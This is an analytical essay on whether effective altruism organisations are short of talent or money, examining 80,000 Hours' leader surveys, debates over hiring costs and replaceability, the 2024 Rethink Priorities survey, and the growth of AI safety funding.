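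In 2025 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on AI risk, which *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach* calls a bet. Its current career guide describes earning to give as "mostly as a baseline", saying that many people could save 100 lives or more this way but that most of its readers could do better. The guide recommends it mainly to people who suit a high-earning career and fit no other high-impact one, and for causes that are especially short of funds. It still cites the surveys, telling readers that organisations often value keeping key staff at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year or more, so being a key employee is probably better than earning to give. That matches the answers for senior hires, but the junior medians were lower, and since 2019 80,000 Hours' 2018 report has carried a warning against relying on the figures. The guide also suggests asking an organisation whether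 it would prefer one's work or one's donations. Jeff, the Google engineer, left after ten years to work on detecting new pandemics, and thinks he does much more good there than he would by donating to the same project.

Funding for AI safety has since grown enormously. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts all donations to the field in 2017 at around $9 million. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave over $400 million in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Jeff's $125,000 would have been 1.4 per cent of the field's funding in 2017, but is about 0.01 per cent of what this one funder plans to spend in 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, runs on a single grant of $36 million, four times what the field received in 2017.

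Coefficient Giving's grantmakers routinely say that a lack of staff limits how much they give. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year, money that would otherwise usually sit in an account for another year. This is partly an employer's account of its own vacancies, and Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder and used to employ the article's author, but 80,000 Hours heard the same from other major funders. Coefficient is also looking for founders. *Project Tailwind*, its call for ambitious new AI safety projects, says there are critical problems "that no one owns".

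However, the conditions of 2017 still apply. 80,000 Hours says that even entry-level grantmaking jobs are hard to get, because funders will trust few people with millions of dollars. It also says that a single call for proposals might bring in 500 projects. People who can judge those projects well are scarce, even if people with another project to propose are not.

More money is probably coming. Anthropic has pledged 5 per cent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. This makes the field's income depend on the value of AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely those companies were to lose something like 80 per cent of their value within two years. One commenter reported an AI model's estimate of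 10 per cent and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that other large AI safety funders are heavily exposed too. After such a crash, a donor whose salary did not depend on AI would matter far more than today, unless slower AI progress also made the money less urgent, as another commenter suggested.

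## The case that the figures could not guide a career choice

If employers valued their staff at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, they could be expected to hire as many people as they could find. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out in October 2018 that this was not happening. The organisations had hired roughly 30 to 50 people in the past year and were turning away applicants who looked well qualified.

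Some employers had not experienced the shortage. Peter Hurford had no trouble finding junior staff for Rethink Priorities and two other charities, and was also turning down strong candidates for senior posts. He felt limited by money, management capacity and the need to avoid growing so fast that the team's culture suffered, and he would not have given up hundreds of thousands of dollars for a good hire. The Life You Can Save, a charity that promotes giving to the world's poor, also said that its constraint was overwhelmingly money and that it could find good candidates if it had more. Benjamin Todd was surprised, because he saw large differences between candidates, and guessed that Hurford should be pickier. Hurford saw the differences too, but said he had still rejected people well worth hiring.

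Open Philanthropy, which had far more money, also rejected many strong candidates. In 2018 it set out to hire five generalist researchers and received more than a hundred strong applications. It interviewed 59 people, offered 17 of them a three-month trial and hired five. An anonymous applicant who had tried for twenty EA jobs without success wrote in *After one year of applying for EA jobs* that knowing how competitive they were would have helped them choose positions more carefully and look at other careers sooner.

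Many others had the same difficulty. In Rethink Charity's 2019 survey of the movement's members, 1,756 people answered a question about what kept them from getting more involved. Twenty-nine per cent said too few jobs suited them, and 23 per cent said it was too hard to get an EA job. Across the whole survey, 607 people had applied to or planned to work at an EA organisation but had never worked at one, compared with 296 who had. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 20 such organisations had 20 to 40 openings a year between them and accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. At that rate, they would need 15 to 30 years to employ all 607. Respondents may have had more than 20 organisations in mind, which would shorten the wait, but people seeking these jobs clearly outnumbered the openings.

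The leaders could still have been right about the value of their staff, because an employer can get hundreds of applicants without finding anyone who can do the job.

### Past hires and future hires

80,000 Hours answered the puzzle by pointing out that leaders had valued people they already employed, not the next hire.

Finding a suitable hire took up the time of senior staff, who could have been making grants or meeting officials instead. The organisations were small, mostly with fewer than 30 people, and could absorb only a few newcomers at once. 80,000 Hours followed advice to hire slowly from Y Combinator, a programme for start-ups. Many projects would not trust a new employee with important tasks until after long training. A bad hire who became disgruntled could demoralise a team and undo the work of several good ones. Selection was also slow. Luke Muehlhauser reported that in Open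 Philanthropy's 2018 round, the assessors mostly could not tell who would fit until about two months into the trial.

In May 2019, 80,000 Hours gave an example of how the cost of hiring could affect these figures. If a hiring round takes a month of senior staff time, and the organisation values that month at $100,000, then someone who has already come through the round is worth $100,000 more to it than an equally able person who has not. Search, selection and training can take over a year, and if the person does not fit, the organisation has to start again. The organisation could therefore value its current researcher at $450,000 and still expect little benefit from advertising for another.

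One forum commenter thought the problem differed by seniority. The commenter wrote that organisations wanted almost everyone who could run a research group or manage operations, because such people needed little supervision and often supervised others. Junior staff needed so much supervision that there would never be enough places for all the talented candidates, even if a manager did nothing but train them.

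Alex Gordon-Brown, who had worked in recruitment outside the movement, accepted most of this but thought it weakened 80,000 Hours' advice. He argued that when someone receives a job offer, the organisation has yet to train them, build trust with them or risk their being a poor fit. It avoids all of this if they earn to give instead, so every reason why hiring is expensive is also a reason to prefer earning to give.

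Rob Wiblin replied that an organisation has already paid about half the hiring costs by the time it makes an offer. He added that donations often pay for new staff, who also have to be hired, so these costs would appear on both sides of the comparison. Gordon-Brown doubted that extra donations would go to new staff, because the organisations were already growing as fast as they felt able to. He thought they would be more likely to spend the money on salaries, advertising or grants to others.

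Todd then tried to show how hiring could be valuable and still rare. An organisation that spends $1 million a year might produce $10 million of value. If another employee added $1 million, the gain would be only 10 per cent, and the organisation's managers might have more important things to do. Gordon-Brown answered that in this case the hire was not worth $1 million. If the managers could have produced $950,000 with the time they spent on the new employee, the net gain was $50,000, and an applicant who could donate more than that should have done so.

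Todd agreed that applicants should deduct the cost of hiring them. He did not think they should also deduct the cost of managing them, because he expected leaders to have done so already. Suppose an employee raises $1 million but costs $100,000 in salary and takes up management time that could have raised $800,000. The leader should then ask for only $100,000 in compensation for losing the employee. Todd guessed that hiring took a month of senior time and that a senior month was worth five junior ones. Over the 36 months in the survey question, this reduces the value of a junior hire by 5/36, or about 14 per cent.

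Todd's deduction reduces the 2018 junior median of $450,000 to about $388,000, still far more than most people could donate in three years. But this result depends on the guess that hiring and training take one month of senior time. If they took six months, the deduction would be 30/36, or 83 per cent, and only $75,000 would remain. Todd's estimate also leaves out the chance that the new employee does not work out.

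It is also unclear whether leaders had deducted management time. Todd was unsure how well they had estimated it, and 80,000 Hours wrote in its 2018 report that it had not got respondents to consider the opportunity cost of their employees' time, which inflated the figures. It later added that management time would be very easy to forget. So even if Todd was right about how leaders should have answered, Gordon-Brown's objection probably holds for the answers they gave.

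### Replaceability

An applicant also needs to know who would otherwise get the job and what that person would do instead. Gordon-Brown imagined two candidates for one post. After all costs, the better one would produce $500,000 of value a year there and the other $400,000. If the organisation hires the better candidate and the other ends up idle, the world gains only $100,000 a year. If the other finds work that is almost as valuable elsewhere, the world gains nearly $500,000. A better candidate who could instead donate $150,000 a year would do more good by earning to give in the first case and by taking the job in the second.

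This helps explain how Hurford and 80,000 Hours could disagree even if both judged the applicants correctly. An employer in this position should pay at most $100,000 a year to have the better candidate apply, because it can hire the other one instead, but a movement that can use both people should be willing to pay almost $500,000.

Gordon-Brown thought the movement had come to assume that rejected candidates would find equally valuable work, an assumption Gordon-Brown had once found credible. By late 2018, Gordon-Brown thought the second candidate was more than 50 per cent likely to spend a long time unemployed or keep an ordinary job and donate a much smaller sum. At exactly 50 per cent, counting those outcomes as worth nothing, the better candidate adds an average of $300,000 a year, which is the $100,000 difference between the two candidates plus half of $400,000. Even this may be too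 high, because the second candidate's next job may also have had a good runner-up. Hurford agreed that a person who narrowly misses one job risks narrowly missing a series of them.

How much this matters depends on the gap between the best candidate and the second best, which 80,000 Hours expected to be large in many cases. In its invented example, three candidates would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, and each would take up $100,000 of a manager's time, leaving net contributions of $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The first produces only 36 per cent more than the second but is worth five times as much to the organisation. Gaps also tend to be wider at the top. Among a hundred people whose heights follow a normal distribution, the tallest and second tallest differ by about as much as the 36th and 50th tallest.

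The argument works only if employers can identify the best candidate in advance. Open Philanthropy's difficulty in judging people before the trial suggests that they often can't.

### What 80,000 Hours conceded

Wiblin wrote in the 2018 discussion that his choice of question had probably been a mistake, because valuing a past hire differed from valuing a future one much more than most readers realised. The survey report had already advised readers not to change their views very much based on the answers.

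That November, 80,000 Hours listed nine misconceptions about talent gaps. Two were inferences that critics had objected to: that hiring must be the top priority for organisations that valued recent hires highly, and that a shortage of skills made jobs easy to get. A typical hiring process accepted 1 to 10 per cent of applicants, so even an employer three times as keen to hire as average would accept only 3 to 30 per cent.

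In keeping with its new preference for naming specific skills, 80,000 Hours listed the people that work on AI lacked:

- machine learning researchers, especially those able to do field-defining work, who understand AI safety;
- operations staff who understand the long-term issues and can run an academic institute or a non-profit with fewer than 50 people;
- strategy and policy researchers who can do "disentanglement research", which means turning a confused new area into questions that others can study;
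- dedicated people with enough policy expertise and standing to work in influential government positions.

Knowing which kind of work was needed was much more useful to an applicant than a dollar figure. Carrick Flynn of the Future of Humanity Institute had argued in 2017 that even extremely talented people could contribute little to other AI policy research until there was more progress on "disentanglement", the work of clarifying the field's basic concepts and questions. Someone who heard only that AI policy was short of talent might have spent years preparing for the wrong job. Shortages could also end quickly. 80,000 Hours had recently seen posts that were once hard to fill attract so many good applicants that employers could not tell the best ones apart.

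In its May 2019 note, 80,000 Hours said there was a good chance the figures were wrong. Leaders could easily picture losing an employee, but not all the ways they would adapt or everything they could do with the money. They might also want their staff to look valuable. Other errors could have made the figures too low, since leaders could forget that a junior employee might later become a manager or do useful work elsewhere.

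It also raised a problem that would remain even if leaders had answered carefully. An organisation that can raise money whenever it needs to will give up a very large donation to keep an employee, so its high figure reflects how little it values extra money. 80,000 Hours thought the answers were most relevant to recent hires considering leaving their employer to earn money to donate to it, and next most relevant to people choosing between working for an organisation and donating to it.

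### The 2024 survey

Rethink Priorities asked the questions separately when it surveyed 25 people at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum. Moss and Sleegers (2025) published the results in *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* on 29 January. Respondents imagined a typical hiring round and named the compensation that would make them indifferent about hiring their second choice instead of their first, and then about leaving the post empty. They also said how much money the EA community would need to receive in place of gaining a person with the same potential lifetime impact as a typical hire.

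| Mean value of | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| First choice over the runner-up | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| First choice over an unfilled post | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| Such a person joining the community | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

The margin over the runner-up is about a third of the value of filling the post, so on average leaders thought the runner-up would do about two-thirds as much good. Most of the dispute between Gordon-Brown and Todd does not affect this comparison, because the organisation pays for a hiring round and trains a new employee whichever candidate it chooses.

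The community figures are harder to reconcile with the large number of people competing for jobs. Rethink Priorities inferred that a project that brought in one more person of junior-hire standard each year would seem to justify a budget of $2 million. That is plausible if the person finds work that uses their abilities, but the gain could be far smaller if they join others already competing for the same posts.

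Respondents' answers to the same question typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. They had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and some told Rethink Priorities that the questions on hiring were particularly hard to understand. Two wrote afterwards that they had felt rushed. The organisers had chosen the forum's attendees with a focus on EA branding and funding decisions, so the respondents may not represent EA employers in general. A member of the survey team guessed that if the high valuations were misleading, the cause was more likely social desirability than confusion.

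Even the margin over the runner-up may be too high. In a discussion of Ball (2025), *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, one commenter gave the medians as $50,000 for junior and $225,000 for senior staff. Another pointed out that, taken literally, the averages meant an employer would be equally happy with its first choice working about two-thirds of full time or its second choice working full time, at the same cost, which the commenter found implausible for most jobs. Respondents probably knew how their first choice had performed but had to imagine how the runner-up would have done. A second hiring round with different tests might also have put someone else first.

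### An illustration

Suppose someone can donate $50,000 a year for three years, a total of $150,000, and has been offered a junior job at an organisation they consider one of the best places to donate. The table compares the donations with three survey means, ignoring the timing of the gifts.

| Estimate for a junior hire | Value | Relative to the donations | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention value, 2018 | $1,050,000 | 7 times | Take the job |
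| Over an unfilled post, 2024 | $272,222 | 1.8 times | Take the job |
| Over the runner-up, 2024 | $88,737 | 0.6 times | Earn to give |

Only the margin over the runner-up favours earning to give, but that figure fits this person's position best if the organisation would otherwise hire the runner-up. For a senior post, even that margin is three times the donations, and the job is better on every measure.

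The margin still leaves out what the runner-up does after being rejected. The junior job would be the better choice only if the runner-up's other work were worth at least another $61,000, about a third of what they would have contributed in this post. The decision can therefore depend on whether rejected candidates find other useful work, which none of the surveys measured.

The fall from $1,050,000 to $88,737 does not mean that staff became less valuable. Rethink Priorities explained that the older figures were retention values covering three years and did not adjust for replaceability. The 2024 questions about employers gave no period. If some respondents were thinking of a single year, the margin over three years would be larger and could exceed $150,000. The two surveys also had different respondents.

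### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The argument has continued with little reference to the original dollar figures. Ball applied for about 25 EA-aligned roles in the first half of 2025. Each attracted hundreds of candidates, and one at Open Philanthropy attracted more than 1,200. Ball thought the movement oversold its demand for people, and that employers should stop running long, expensive searches when good candidates were already looking for work.

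Several people who recruit disagreed. One commenter thought that most of the 1,200 applications would have been automated or careless. An 80,000 Hours employee had received only 91 to 137 applications in each of five hiring rounds there. The best evidence of a continuing shortage came from a careers organisation for animal advocacy, which had published about 3,000 jobs between 2021 and 2024 and classed some 380 of them as high-impact. Employers had readvertised 18 per cent of the high-impact jobs, compared with 2.5 per cent of the rest. So some posts were hard to fill, but the figures don't show how many able people the employers had turned down first.

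Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asked why organisations with money did not create more jobs if the problems they worked on were so urgent. Conor Barnes, who manages 80,000 Hours' job board, said that applicants with excellent credentials often lacked the particular skills and background knowledge a role required, and that organisations lacked the management capacity to take on more people. Barnes added that many impactful jobs were outside EA organisations.

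Nick replied that technology companies that badly needed staff during the pandemic had hired aggressively and trained people who were not a perfect fit. He argued that if management capacity was the limit, funders should pay for middle managers and training. Another commenter compared the movement to a restaurant that advertises its tacos widely but runs out after fifty customers. Hearing that the tacos are delicious is unlikely to console the people who miss out. The commenter wanted the advertising to continue but to give people an accurate idea of their chances.
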